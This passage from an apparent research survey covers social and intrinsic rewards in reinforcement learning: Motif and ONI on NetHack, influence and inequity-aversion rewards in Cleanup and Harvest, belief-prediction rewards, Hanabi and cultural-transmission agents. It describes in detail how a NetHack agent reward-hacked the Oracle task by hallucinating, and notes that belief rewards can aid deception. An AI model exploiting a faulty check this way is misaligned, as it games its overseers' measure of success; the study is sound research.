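This is smallest at P = 0.5, so training moves the two scores closer together. The finished reward model gave high scores to opening a door, finding a hidden passage, going downstairs and killing a newt, and low scores to kicking a kitten. It also tended to score longer messages higher, though "It's a wall." was unexpectedly among the messages it scored highest.

In the third phase, an agent learns to play with the help of these scores. The software first rescales them to an average of zero and a fixed spread. The reward for a message m is then

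r_int(m) = score(m) / N(m)³ if score(m) is at least ε, and 0 otherwise

Here N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the current game, and ε is a threshold that Klissarov and colleagues set at the median score. They call the result an intrinsic reward, but it counts as a social signal in this report, so "preference reward" is a less confusing name.

The threshold is needed because the language model makes mistakes. An agent sees dull messages thousands of times, so even small errors in their scores could add up to enough reward that the agent seeks them out. Setting the lower half of the scores to zero removes much of this noise. But it also removes the penalties, so the agent isn't penalized for kicking a kitten.

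The division by N³ stops the agent from repeating itself. A message with a score of 1 earns 1 the first time, 0.125 the second time and 0.037 the third. Its total for one game never exceeds about 1.2, however often it appears. Klissarov and colleagues found the division essential. The language model preferred messages about armour and weapons. A good player would pick up and use such items, but the agent's action set did not allow that. Without the division, the agent got caught in endless loops around them. The count restarts with every new game, so the preference reward does not fade over training as RND's bonus does.

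The agent learns from the weighted sum

r = α₁·r_int + α₂·r_task

Klissarov and colleagues used α₁ = 0.1 throughout. They set α₂ to 0.1 when the task reward was the game score, and to 10 for tasks with a single reward of 50 on completion. Before discounting, completing such a task therefore adds 500 to the agent's total, the same as 5,000 different messages with a score of 1 each.

### Three agents and their habits

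Klissarov and colleagues trained one agent on the game score alone, one on the preference reward alone, and one on both. The preference-only agent scored higher than the score-only agent, and the mixed agent scored highest. Increasing the weight on the game score beyond 0.1 tended to make the mixed agent worse, until it was no better than the score-only agent.

This result is less surprising given that the language model was prompted to favour a high score and told three ways to get one. When Klissarov and colleagues removed this hint, the preference-only agent scored significantly lower but still performed well. They also gave every message the same value, which kept the count but removed the language model's judgement. That version was not competitive with Motif, so the judgement itself was helping the agent.

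Part of the gain probably comes from when the rewards arrive. An agent trained on the score has to learn that opening a door now may lead to gold many steps later, while the preference reward rewards the agent as soon as it opens the door. Klissarov and colleagues call this an anticipatory reward and compare it to a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation.

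The three agents played quite differently:

- The score-only agent rushed downstairs, collecting points for new levels and the gold in them, and met dangerous monsters before it was strong enough to fight them.
- The preference-only agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer.
- The mixed agent fought better than the score-only agent and went deeper than the preference-only one. It collected the most gold and points, but lived for less time than the preference-only agent.

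The agents also differed in how often they killed the pet that accompanies the player from the start. The score-only agent killed its pet in 99.4% of games. Killing the pet earns points, and a living pet may kill monsters that the agent could have killed for points. The preference-only agent killed its pet in 33.4% of games, although this figure varied a lot (±25 percentage points). Its lower rate fits the reward model's low scores for attacking pets, but because of the threshold, those scores could not penalize an attack. The agent may instead have killed its pet less often because other actions earned more reward.

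A designer can change these habits by editing the prompt. Compared with an agent trained from the prompt without hints, one whose prompt favoured gold collected 106% more gold, and one whose prompt favoured combat killed 150% more monsters. A prompt that favoured descending had a smaller effect (17%). The combat prompt, which didn't specify whom to spare, also raised the rank of the message for confirming an attack on the little dog.

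Klissarov and colleagues also tested tasks that reward the agent only for reaching a particular level. Ordinary methods could reach the second level, and RND ended with a higher success rate there than Motif. Agents trained on the task reward alone or with RND never reached the third or fourth level. Motif made significant progress on these tasks with the preference reward alone, and more with both rewards.

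### The hallucinated oracle

The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels. No earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations, but the mixed agent succeeded about 30% of the time. Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent play and found that it almost never left the first level.

D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, explains how the software decides that the agent has succeeded. It checks whether the Oracle's symbol is on a square near the agent, and doesn't check whether the Oracle is really there. The agent exploited this as follows:

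1. It stayed alive on the first level, often for thousands of steps, until a monster called a yellow mold appeared.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees each monster as some random other creature.
3. It found another monster and stood near it without attacking.
4. The monster's appearance kept changing until it happened to look like the Oracle, and the software gave the agent its reward.

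A reader of D'Oro's post doubted that this could work. The game has about 385 types of monster, so the chance of seeing the Oracle on any one turn is small. The reader calculated that a 30% chance would take about 137 turns next to a monster, which a beginner's character probably wouldn't survive. One of the paper's two lead authors looked into it and replied that the agent had found a way around this too. Pressing Enter changes the hallucinated creature without using a turn, so the monster doesn't get to attack. If each press draws one of the 385 types at random, 1,000 presses give about a 93% chance of seeing the Oracle.

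D'Oro calls the behaviour wireheading, which means interfering with one's own senses or reward signal instead of achieving the goal. The behaviour also fits the broader definition of reward hacking.

Accounts differ on how often the trick worked. D'Oro and the 2023 paper give about 30%, while Dharna and colleagues, writing in 2026, give 40%. Dharna and colleagues cite the version of the paper published at a conference in 2024 but don't explain the difference. The higher figure could come from later runs or a different way of averaging them, though neither explanation has been confirmed. Klissarov and colleagues have released the training curves for each task and run, so someone could check the original figure.

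In one experiment, Klissarov and colleagues changed the agent's behaviour by rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning almost the same. The new version called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked which was more likely to show improvement, and told the language model to comment on its uncertainty. An agent trained with the resulting preference reward went down through the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference when the task was to maximise the score. There are many ways to earn points, so a small change in the preferences matters less than in a task with only a couple of routes to success.

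The second experiment used a corrected check that did not count success while the agent was hallucinating. The mixed agent still solved the task, but less often than before.

| Rewards | Does a hallucinated Oracle count? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Yes | Never succeeds |
| Preference reward only | Yes | Never succeeds |
| Both | Yes | Succeeds about 30% of the time, by hallucinating |
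| Both, reworded prompt | Yes | Goes down to find the real Oracle |
| Both | No | Finds the real Oracle, at a lower success rate |

### Was the combination to blame?

Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where two rewards each lead to acceptable behaviour when optimised alone, but to bad behaviour when optimised together. D'Oro argues that the preference reward gave the agent general abilities, which gave it more opportunities to exploit the task reward. He suspects that similar problems could arise in chat models trained on several rewards. ChatGPT was trained this way in the 2025 update that included user approval among its reward signals.

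A simpler explanation is that the task reward was always exploitable, and the preference reward made the agent skilled enough to exploit it. D'Oro's account comes close to this. He also acknowledges that the agent trained on the task reward alone was acceptable only because it was incompetent. That agent never found the Oracle, real or hallucinated, so its harmless behaviour is weak evidence that its reward was sound. Dharna and colleagues describe the case as a familiar kind of reward hacking by a much more competent agent.

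A little arithmetic helps to separate the two explanations. A policy's return under the mixture is the weighted sum of its returns under the two rewards:

J_mix(π) = α₁·J_int(π) + α₂·J_task(π)

If an honest search for the Oracle scores higher than hallucinating under both rewards, it also scores higher under their weighted sum, for any positive weights.

A mixture of rewards can still lead to harmful behaviour by favouring a compromise. Suppose policy A earns 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second, policy B earns 0 and 10, and policy C earns 8 under both. An agent trained on either reward alone will choose A or B. With equal weights, the totals are 10, 10 and 16, so an agent trained on the sum will choose C. If A and B are harmless and C is harmful, this would be misalignment by composition in a strong sense, because training on either reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

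The Oracle task does not look like such a case, because its reward was already hackable, by the definition from Skalse and colleagues, before anyone added a second reward. The task reward is 50 whether the Oracle is real or hallucinated. The mixed agent succeeded more often by hallucinating than it did when only the real Oracle counted. At those success rates, hallucinating yields more task reward on average, at least before discounting. An expert player who nearly always reached the Oracle would earn more than the hallucinating agent, but none of these agents was close to that level.

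The simpler explanation doesn't easily account for the agent trained with the reworded prompt, which was skilled enough to reach the real Oracle but did not hallucinate. Skill alone therefore doesn't determine which route an agent takes. The route may depend on chance, because an agent that happens to reach the Oracle a few times without hallucinating gets better at doing so and has less reason to try anything else.

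Another possibility is that the original preference reward led the agent towards the trick. Its highest-rated messages included several about killing monsters and two prompts to eat a corpse. An agent that seeks out these messages will eventually kill and eat a yellow mold. The preference reward gives it much less reason to stand next to a monster without fighting, so it would have learned that step from the task reward.

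An experiment could separate these explanations by giving agents the same skills in different ways. Researchers could train some agents with the original preference reward and some with the reworded version, and have others imitate human games. They would select agents that survive for similar lengths of time and fight about equally well. They would then remove every reward except the one for finding the Oracle and continue training, with a KL penalty to keep the agents from losing their skills before they first succeed. There are three main outcomes to look for:

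- If agents from all three groups learn to hallucinate, the faulty task reward and enough skill are sufficient.
- If only those trained with the original preference reward do, the habits it taught them matter more than their general skill.
- If none of them do, but agents from the first group do when the preference reward stays on, the two rewards have to act together.

The answer affects what designers should test. If skill is enough, they can look for flaws by training their most capable agent on each reward separately. If the rewards have to act together, these tests can miss the problem, and designers have to test every mixture they plan to use. The reworded prompt suggests they may also have to repeat the tests after small changes to a prompt.

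### ONI: learning the preferences during play

Motif needs a large collection of game messages before training starts. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* that Motif's collection came from agents trained on the game score for a billion steps. A designer who already has a reward that works this well needs Motif less, and one who doesn't may be unable to collect varied messages. However, the collection doesn't have to come from strong players. When Klissarov and colleagues removed every pair that included a screen from a game scoring above 700 points, the agent's performance dropped only slightly.

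Zheng and colleagues built a system called ONI that learns the preference reward while the agent plays. The agent's new messages go into a queue, and a language model on a separate computer labels as many as it can, starting with the most recent. It can't keep up with the game. Over 2 billion steps, it labelled about 810,000 messages, or one for every 2,500 steps. ONI therefore needs a way to reward messages that the language model has not yet seen, and Zheng and colleagues compared three:

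- Retrieval stores each message with a label of helpful (1) or unhelpful (0) and looks it up when it appears again. A message without a label earns nothing.
- Classification trains a network on these labels, so that it can also judge new messages. The reward is still 1 or 0.
- Ranking compares pairs of messages, as Motif does, and produces a graded score.

Classification matched Motif on the score task and on reaching the third and fourth levels, but did worse on the Oracle task. When agents received only the preference reward, classification beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. Ranking did not significantly improve on classification, even though it can distinguish a few coins from a large treasure. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their agents saw too little of the game for such distinctions to matter. Retrieval came close to classification, but its performance dropped sharply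 with only 1% of the labels, while classification's did not.

An even cruder method did nearly as well on these tasks. It rewarded messages whose words resembled those in a written description of the goal, without querying a language model. Zheng and colleagues then gave it two opposite goals, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold. The two descriptions share most of their words, and the resulting agents behaved almost identically, while ONI's agents followed the goal they were given. Standard NetHack tasks are thus a poor test of how much a language model's understanding contributes. Repetition was a problem for the word-matching method too, which failed completely without a term that discouraged repeated messages within a game.

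Zheng and colleagues kept the original Oracle task in their tests and considered it a hard problem, although they knew that agents could cheat at it. Its success rate counts real and hallucinated Oracles together, so Motif's lead over ONI on this task doesn't show which agent was better at finding the real Oracle. Learning the preferences online doesn't prevent the cheating, because ONI's language model rates the text of messages, while the faulty check uses symbols on the map.

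## Reward for influencing other agents in social dilemmas

The agents in the Atari and NetHack experiments each learned alone. When several agents learn in the same game, each agent's reward can depend on what the others do, and agents that each maximise their own score may all score lower than they could have. One proposed remedy is a social reward that agents receive for changing what other agents do. In two test games, this reward more than doubled the group's total score, although its formula does not measure whether the change helps the other agents.

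### Cleanup and Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which five agents move around a grid and earn 1 for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, the apples grow in a field, and waste that builds up in a separate body of water slows their growth. Above a certain level of waste, no apples grow. Each episode starts just above that level, so nobody can earn anything until some agent leaves the field to clean the water. Cleaning earns nothing in itself, and the new apples go to whoever is in the field.

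In Harvest, apples regrow faster when there are more apples nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing an apple if there are at least three close by, but only a 0.5% chance if there is one. The average wait rises from 20 steps to 200 as agents thin out a patch, and a patch they have picked bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can also fire a beam that deducts 50 points from another agent and 1 point from the agent that fires it.

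Hughes and colleagues sort policies into cooperating ones (such as cleaning, or leaving sparse patches alone) and defecting ones. A game that lasts many steps is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

1. Players do better when all of them cooperate than when all of them defect.
2. A cooperator does better among other cooperators than among defectors.
3. Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate ("fear"), when many others do ("greed"), or in both cases.

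To check that their games are social dilemmas, they altered the rules to force some agents to cooperate or defect, and compared the payoffs. In both games, defecting also brings an immediate reward while the harm comes later, so a learning agent struggles to connect the two. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) found in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* that agents without a social reward ended up with a group total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. The Harvest figure is what a group gets if everyone picks apples as fast as they can.

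### How the influence reward works

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents the reward

r = α·e + β·c

Here e is the task reward, c measures the agent's influence on others, and α and β are mixing weights. They call c an intrinsic reward, but it depends on how other agents respond, which makes it a social signal. For one influencer and one other agent, the software calculates c as follows:

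1. The influencer acts, and the software looks up the other agent's action probabilities given that action. Call these p.
2. The software replaces the influencer's action with actions it might have taken instead, keeps everything else the same, and looks up the other agent's probabilities each time.
3. It averages these probabilities, giving more weight to actions that the influencer was more likely to take. Call the result q. It describes how the other agent would behave without knowing what the influencer did.
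4. It compares p with q using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another: c = Σ p·ln(p/q), summed over the other agent's possible actions.

If there are several other agents, the software adds up the results. Suppose the other agent can either clean or collect apples. After the influencer's actual move it cleans with probability 0.9, and on average it cleans with probability 0.5. Then

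c = 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Small shifts in probability bring very little reward. If the probability of cleaning had risen only to 0.6, c would be 0.02.

To earn much from influence, an agent must vary its behaviour in ways that others respond to. The average of 0.5 could arise because the influencer makes two moves equally often, and the other agent cleans with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. Each move then earns 0.37. If the influencer made the first move 99% of the time, q would be about 0.89 and that move would earn almost nothing. The rare second move would earn about 1.7, but the average over both would drop to 0.02. The average of c over the influencer's choices equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much one agent's action reveals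 about the other's.

### Three versions and their results

The basic version makes two strong assumptions. First, training is centralised, because calculating c requires access to the other agents' policies. Second, influence runs only one way. The influencers act first, the other agents see what they did, and no agent belongs to both groups. Otherwise, two agents' choices could each depend on the other's at the same moment.

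Jaques and colleagues compared the basic version with two baselines. The first was A3C, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. In the second, agents could see one another's actions, even beyond their normal field of view, but received no influence reward. Seeing the actions helped, but the influence reward eventually led to significantly higher total group reward in both games.

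A high-scoring group in Cleanup shows how influence can help. The single influencer moved only to go after apples, while the others wandered about waiting for apples to grow. When the influencer set off towards an apple that another agent couldn't see, its movement revealed that the apple was there. When it stayed still, an agent that had been cleaning could infer that no apples had grown yet. The influencer had in effect developed a binary signal that the others could use to find apples.

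The other agents had a reason to respond to this signal because it helped them earn task reward. But with the best settings for Cleanup, the software also gave the influence reward to the agents being influenced, so they had some reason to respond even to useless signals. The best settings for the basic version also used other measures of how much the probabilities had changed instead of the KL divergence. Jaques and colleagues say the method is robust to this choice.

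In the second version, each agent sends one of a small set of symbols at every step, and the others receive it at the next step. The software calculates c as before, but measures how the symbol changed the other agents' actions. Agents learn which symbols to send partly or wholly from the influence reward, while they learn how to move and collect apples from the task reward alone. In Cleanup, the best results came with α = 0 for the symbols, so influence was the only reward for sending them.

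The third version removes the need for centralised training. Each agent trains its own network to predict what the others will do next, and uses it to estimate how they would have reacted if it had acted differently. Every agent can influence every other, because the software measures the effect one step later. An agent receives the influence reward only for influencing agents it can see, since its predictions about the rest are less reliable. This may encourage agents to stay close together.

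The table shows the group totals at the end of training, with the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues for comparison.

| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through symbols | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with modelled agents | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the task-only agents in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The figures come from the best settings in a random search, with five runs each. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues also excluded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Such a failure raises the group's total because the remaining agents are less likely to use up the apples. The influence agents still did better than their baselines when the researchers multiplied the totals by a measure of equality.

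Agents can earn a high total reward even when it is divided very unequally. Jaques and colleagues also trained each agent on its own task reward plus a share of everyone else's. A share of 0.85 worked best and raised the total reward in both games. But in every Cleanup solution with a total above 20, at least one agent earned nothing or lost points.

*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, combined curiosity with empowerment, a reward for having control over one's future, and found no conclusive evidence that these rewards changed the results in these games. However, the thesis used PPO, a different learning algorithm, without tuning its settings, and PPO did not succeed in Harvest at all. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward that draws on both curiosity and influence to help groups of agents explore.

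### Who benefits from the influence?

The formula measures the size of a change in behaviour but ignores its direction. In the worked example, the influencer would also earn 0.37 if its move cut the other agent's probability of cleaning from 0.5 to 0.1. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) argue in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that ignoring direction limits the formula's usefulness for encouraging cooperation. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent might gain influence uncooperatively, and that the outcome may depend on the task and on the balance between the two weights.

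They also tested the reward in a small game in which one agent is trapped in a box. Another agent can open the box or eat apples, which never run out. Agents trained on the task reward alone never opened it, while agents with the influence reward did so in 88% of episodes. Freeing the trapped agent greatly changes what it does next, so helping it was an effective way to gain influence. The paper describes no equally effective way to gain influence by causing harm, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would choose to help or harm if it could do either.

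Cleanup and Harvest do give agents a harmful option, the fining beam. An agent that fired at anyone who came close could make the others turn back, and the formula would count this as influence. In Harvest, this might protect a patch from overpicking or let one agent keep the patch for itself. Jaques and colleagues don't report how often their agents fined one another. The groups' high totals suggest that fines were rare, since each hit lowers the group's total by 51 points, but a threat can work even if an agent seldom carries it out.

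They argue that harmful influence isn't a problem in the version with symbols. A listener learns its actions from the task reward alone and can ignore any symbol, so it should respond only if the symbol helps it earn more. In 100 runs per game with varied settings, agents that others influenced more also tended to earn more task reward (correlation 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest).

This is encouraging, but agents that learn better for some other reason might both earn more reward and use symbols better. The argument also concerns the listener's interests, which may conflict with the group's. A symbol that leads a listener to the last apples in a patch helps the listener and harms everyone else. Jaques and colleagues add that their agents met repeatedly, so a sender of unreliable symbols would have lost influence over time. An agent that met a listener only once might benefit from lying.

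They report no harmful influence in their experiments, but a related reward has produced dominance. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated two mechanical agents joined by a tendon, each acting to increase its own empowerment. Agents of similar strength cooperated, but when one was stronger, a dominance hierarchy emerged. This is only indirect evidence about the influence reward, because these agents sought control over their own futures rather than influence over each other. Shah and colleagues also define an altruistic version, in which an agent increases another agent's empowerment instead of its own. This version specifies who should benefit, which the influence reward does not.

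Zhou and colleagues address the problem by measuring how an action changes the other agent's expected return, with a plus or minus sign. Their agent, called a Reciprocator, keeps a running balance of how much the other agent has helped or harmed it, minus what it has done in return. Its social reward at each step is

balance × effect of its action on the other agent's expected return

If the balance is +2, an action that raises the other agent's expected return by 0.5 earns the Reciprocator a reward of 1, and an action that lowers it by 0.5 earns −1. If the balance is −2, the signs flip and the Reciprocator is rewarded for harming the other agent. Retaliating moves the balance back towards zero, which limits how long the punishment lasts. Zhou and colleagues report that Reciprocators can lead purely self-interested learners to act in mutually beneficial ways. Their method uses only the game's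 ordinary actions, while other methods let agents change one another's rewards directly. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) warns that changing rewards directly can create self-reinforcing feedback loops.

### Aversion to unequal payoffs

Hughes and colleagues took their social reward from an economic model of human fairness. Each agent receives

u = r − A·(average amount by which others are ahead) − G·(average amount by which others are behind)

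Here r is the task reward. They compare A to envy and G to guilt. Both averages are over all the other agents, but agents who aren't ahead count as zero for envy, and agents who aren't behind count as zero for guilt. Agents rarely collect apples at the same moment, so the comparison uses a running total of each agent's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade. The best results came with A = 5 and G = 0.05. With these values, if one of five agents has a running total of 2 and the rest have 1 each, guilt lowers the leader's reward by 0.05 and envy lowers each of the others' rewards by 5 × ¼ = 1.25.

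Guilt worked well in Cleanup. An agent that collects apples while others clean immediately loses reward for getting ahead of them, so it doesn't have to learn about the long-term harm from experience. The quickest way to reduce the loss is to clean, because this lets the others collect more. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt term, its benefit disappeared. But guilty agents are easy to exploit, so the method works only if a large share of the group has the guilt term.

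Envy worked better in Harvest, where a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who picked too many. The group lost a lot of reward to the fines. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining an agent for staying in the field doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

Envy also made agents harm others for no material gain. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it, though agents trained on task reward alone had no reason to.

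Unlike the influence reward, inequity aversion requires agents to see one another's rewards. Inequity aversion is based on human behaviour, but that doesn't show that people solve Cleanup the way the agents do. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) points out that researchers had used learning agents in Cleanup as a model of human behaviour without testing the model on human players.

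### Social preferences produced by evolution

Wang and colleagues let a simulated evolutionary process choose the social reward. A small neural network looked at the recent rewards of all five players and produced an extra reward for its agent. Agents learned their policies by reinforcement learning, while over a longer period the software copied and slightly altered the reward networks that did best. The results depended on how it chose partners and measured success:

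- With a separate network for each agent, judged by that agent's own score, and random partners, agents did no better than the baseline in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.
- When the software grouped agents with others that had recently been about as cooperative, the same kind of network led to very high totals. Grouping agents this way without a reward network had no effect.
- When all five players shared one network, judged by the group's total, they matched the inequity-averse agents even with random partners.

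A network that makes its agent cooperate is at a disadvantage if other players exploit that agent, so selection on individual scores tends to remove the network. The other two arrangements ensure that cooperation benefits players with similar networks. In the shared version, the designers still built in a group objective by selecting for the total score, but they didn't have to work out which social reward would achieve it.

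The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, finding other agents' rewards rewarding was enough, while Harvest seemed to require a more complicated rule. A designer who copied a social reward from one game to the other might therefore choose the wrong one. Wang and colleagues assumed that agents know one another's rewards exactly.

### Predicting another agent's beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, based a social reward on beliefs instead of actions or payoffs:

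r = r_task + λ·r_belief

The belief reward is the negative of the agent's error in predicting what the other agents believe. An agent can increase this reward by understanding the others better or by making their beliefs easier to predict. It may therefore have a reason to change their beliefs, but the formula doesn't reward changing them in itself.

The reward for influencing other agents was tested in a game with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two "good" agents can work out which landmark is the target, and they try to get close to it while keeping an adversary away. The adversary has to guess the target from their movements. All the agents in the comparison also learned to form beliefs about the game, such as which landmark is the target.

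| Who receives the belief reward? | Good agents' score | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Good agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

The belief reward helped whichever side received it and hurt the other side. Predicting what others believe is as useful for deceiving them, or for detecting their deception, as it is for cooperating with them. The results are preliminary and come from five runs per setting in one simple game.

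### Three rewards in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another clues. All players share one score, so there is no social dilemma, but a clue is useful only if it leads a teammate to play better. In a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Jayakody, Rosati and Rajendran trained agents for this game on

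r = 0.495·r_task + 0.01·r_learned + 0.495·r_novelty

The novelty bonus is RND, as in the Atari experiments. The learned reward comes from a network trained so that agents who learn from its output earn more task reward. The network can't learn what is useful until the agents have earned some task reward, and the novelty bonus is meant to help them do that. Neither bonus is a social signal, so the study tests whether agents can learn to coordinate without one.

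Jayakody and colleagues ran each method ten times. Agents with the full mixture of rewards had the highest average score. They scored statistically significantly higher than agents with the task reward alone (p = 0.013) and agents with the task and learned rewards (p = 0.011), but not agents with the task reward and novelty bonus (p = 0.061). The study therefore doesn't establish that adding the learned reward improves scores when agents already have the novelty bonus.

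The researchers chose the weights by trying combinations of seven values, with three runs each. The best weight for the learned reward was 0.01, the smallest they tried, and they suggest that larger weights can hurt performance. The full mixture had more possible combinations than the two-part ones, so there were more chances to find a good setting for it. All the agents shared the same networks, so the scores don't show how well they would play with unfamiliar partners.

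## Agents that learn to follow an expert from task reward alone

In Cleanup and Harvest, designers added a social reward to the task reward. Other agents can also shape what an agent learns from task reward alone, if watching them helps it earn more. A team at Google's DeepMind described such agents in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). The agents learned to follow an expert around an unfamiliar world, remember its route and repeat it after the expert had left. They also followed a partner that took a wrong route, even though they could see the points they were losing.

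### A task that makes following worthwhile

The agents move around a simulated 3D landscape, GoalCycle3D, which contains several coloured spheres. Each episode has a hidden, randomly chosen order for visiting the spheres, which repeats once completed. An agent earns 1 point for the first sphere it visits and 1 point for each later sphere that continues the order in either direction. It loses 1 point for visiting a wrong sphere and then has to restart the sequence from that sphere.

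With five spheres, random guessing loses points on average. After the first sphere or a wrong one, two of the other four spheres are correct, because the order works in both directions, so a random choice averages 0 points. After a correct step, the direction is settled and only one of the four is correct, so the average falls to −0.5. An agent that always chose at random would make 40% of its moves after a correct step and lose about 0.2 points per move overall.

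An expert makes the task much easier. In training, the expert is a scripted bot that knows the order. The agent detects objects and other players with a simulated laser sensor. It also receives its own latest reward as an input, but not the bot's score.

To measure how much an agent gains from the expert, the team compared its scores with the expert present throughout (A_full), with the expert present for the first half only (A_half), and alone (A_solo). If E is the expert's own score, the measure of cultural transmission is

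CT = ½·(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½·(A_half − A_solo)/E

The table shows three idealised agents whose expert scores 20.

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task without help | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows but does not remember | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

The first agent is the most capable of the three but has the lowest CT, because CT measures only what the agent gets from the expert.

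### The ingredients and what happened without them

The team named the agent MEDAL-ADR after its components: memory, an expert, dropout, an attention loss and automatic domain randomisation. They tested each component by training agents without it, with ten runs per version.

The agent's memory comes from a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. When the team replaced it with a network of the same size but no memory, the agent scored zero. Agents that trained without an expert also scored zero. They learned to avoid the spheres altogether, which makes sense if random visits lose points.

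Expert dropout makes the expert bot disappear and reappear at random during an episode. While the bot is hidden, the agent has to rely on what it remembers. At the initial setting, the bot switched between visible and hidden about once every 90 steps in 1,800-step episodes. Agents whose expert was always present learned faster at first, but became dependent on it and could not solve the task alone.

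The attention loss is an auxiliary loss that trains the network to predict, from its memory, where the expert is relative to the agent. Without this loss, the agent treated the expert as background noise and scored zero. In agents trained with the loss, the team found a few units that tracked whether the expert was present, but it found none in agents trained without the loss.

None of these components rewards imitation. The agent earns 1 point for a correct sphere whether it copied the bot or guessed. The attention loss does not reward following, since an agent could predict the bot's position perfectly while walking the other way. Imitation learning, by contrast, trains an agent directly to match a demonstrator's actions.

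Although the agents' only reward came from the task, their training also included an attention loss, which had a weight of 10 relative to the main training loss. Without it, the agents did not learn to use the expert. The designers therefore built in attention to the expert and left the agents to learn what to do with the information.

The last ingredient, automatic domain randomisation (ADR), varies the worlds. The team first trained agents without it in a small, flat world with four spheres. The agents explored, then learned to follow the bot (CT of about 0.75), and then learned to remember its route (CT near 1). After that, CT fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agents had begun to test possible orders for visiting the spheres themselves. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the peer-reviewed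 version of the work, that the agents even outscored the bot because it always went through the centre of each sphere, while they only touched the edge.

The team wanted to study copying, so they used ADR to keep the agents from reaching this last stage. When CT rises above 0.85, ADR widens the range of worlds, adding larger areas, rougher ground, more obstacles and different bot speeds and dropout rates. When CT falls below 0.75, it narrows the range. Agents that started with the hardest settings learned almost nothing, and those trained on a random mix of settings reached only half the CT of the full version.

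### How well the agents remember

To test recall, the team let the expert accompany the agent for 900 steps, then removed it for several periods of 900 steps each. MEDAL-ADR kept scoring well for several periods without the expert, although it had never trained on an episode longer than 1,800 steps. An agent trained without dropout could not keep scoring well through even the first period without the expert.

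MEDAL-ADR also remembered routes demonstrated by a person. A member of the team who knew the correct order played each test world, and the software replayed the recording beside the agent. Although the agent had trained only with bots, CT reached 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres. CT was lower with five. All the recordings came from one player, so the team makes no claim about how the agent would do with people in general.

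The agents copied the expert very closely. Each order has two equally good directions, and the expert demonstrated one of them. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction. If the expert's presence had merely encouraged the agent to explore, about half would have gone the other way. The team could not tell whether the agent remembered a path through the landscape or the order of the colours. They suggest separating these possibilities by moving the spheres at the moment the expert leaves.

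The agent could also cope with an expert that moved erratically, though it had never trained with one. When the team added random noise to the bot's movements, the agent could still work out and remember the route with up to 30% noise, and it could still follow the bot with 50% noise.

### The anti-expert

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired MEDAL-ADR with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. If the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, for example, the bot could visit 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. An agent that follows the bot loses a point at every sphere after the first, so it would score 1 − 19 = −18 over 20 spheres.

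The researchers ran each pairing 100 times in worlds with obstacles and five spheres, and the partner stayed for the whole episode. The agent kept following the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy. Doing nothing or acting at random usually earns 0 or 1 point, because an agent that enters few spheres can lose few points.

Shah and colleagues use this case to explain goal misgeneralization. They define it as happening when a system in a new situation keeps the abilities it needs for the intended goal, but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. The system does not have to represent that other goal internally or want anything. With the anti-expert, the agent still moved skilfully around obstacles, but towards the wrong spheres. They contrast this with a test in which they flipped the agent's observations upside down. The agent got stuck in one place, so it had lost its abilities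 and was not competently pursuing any goal.

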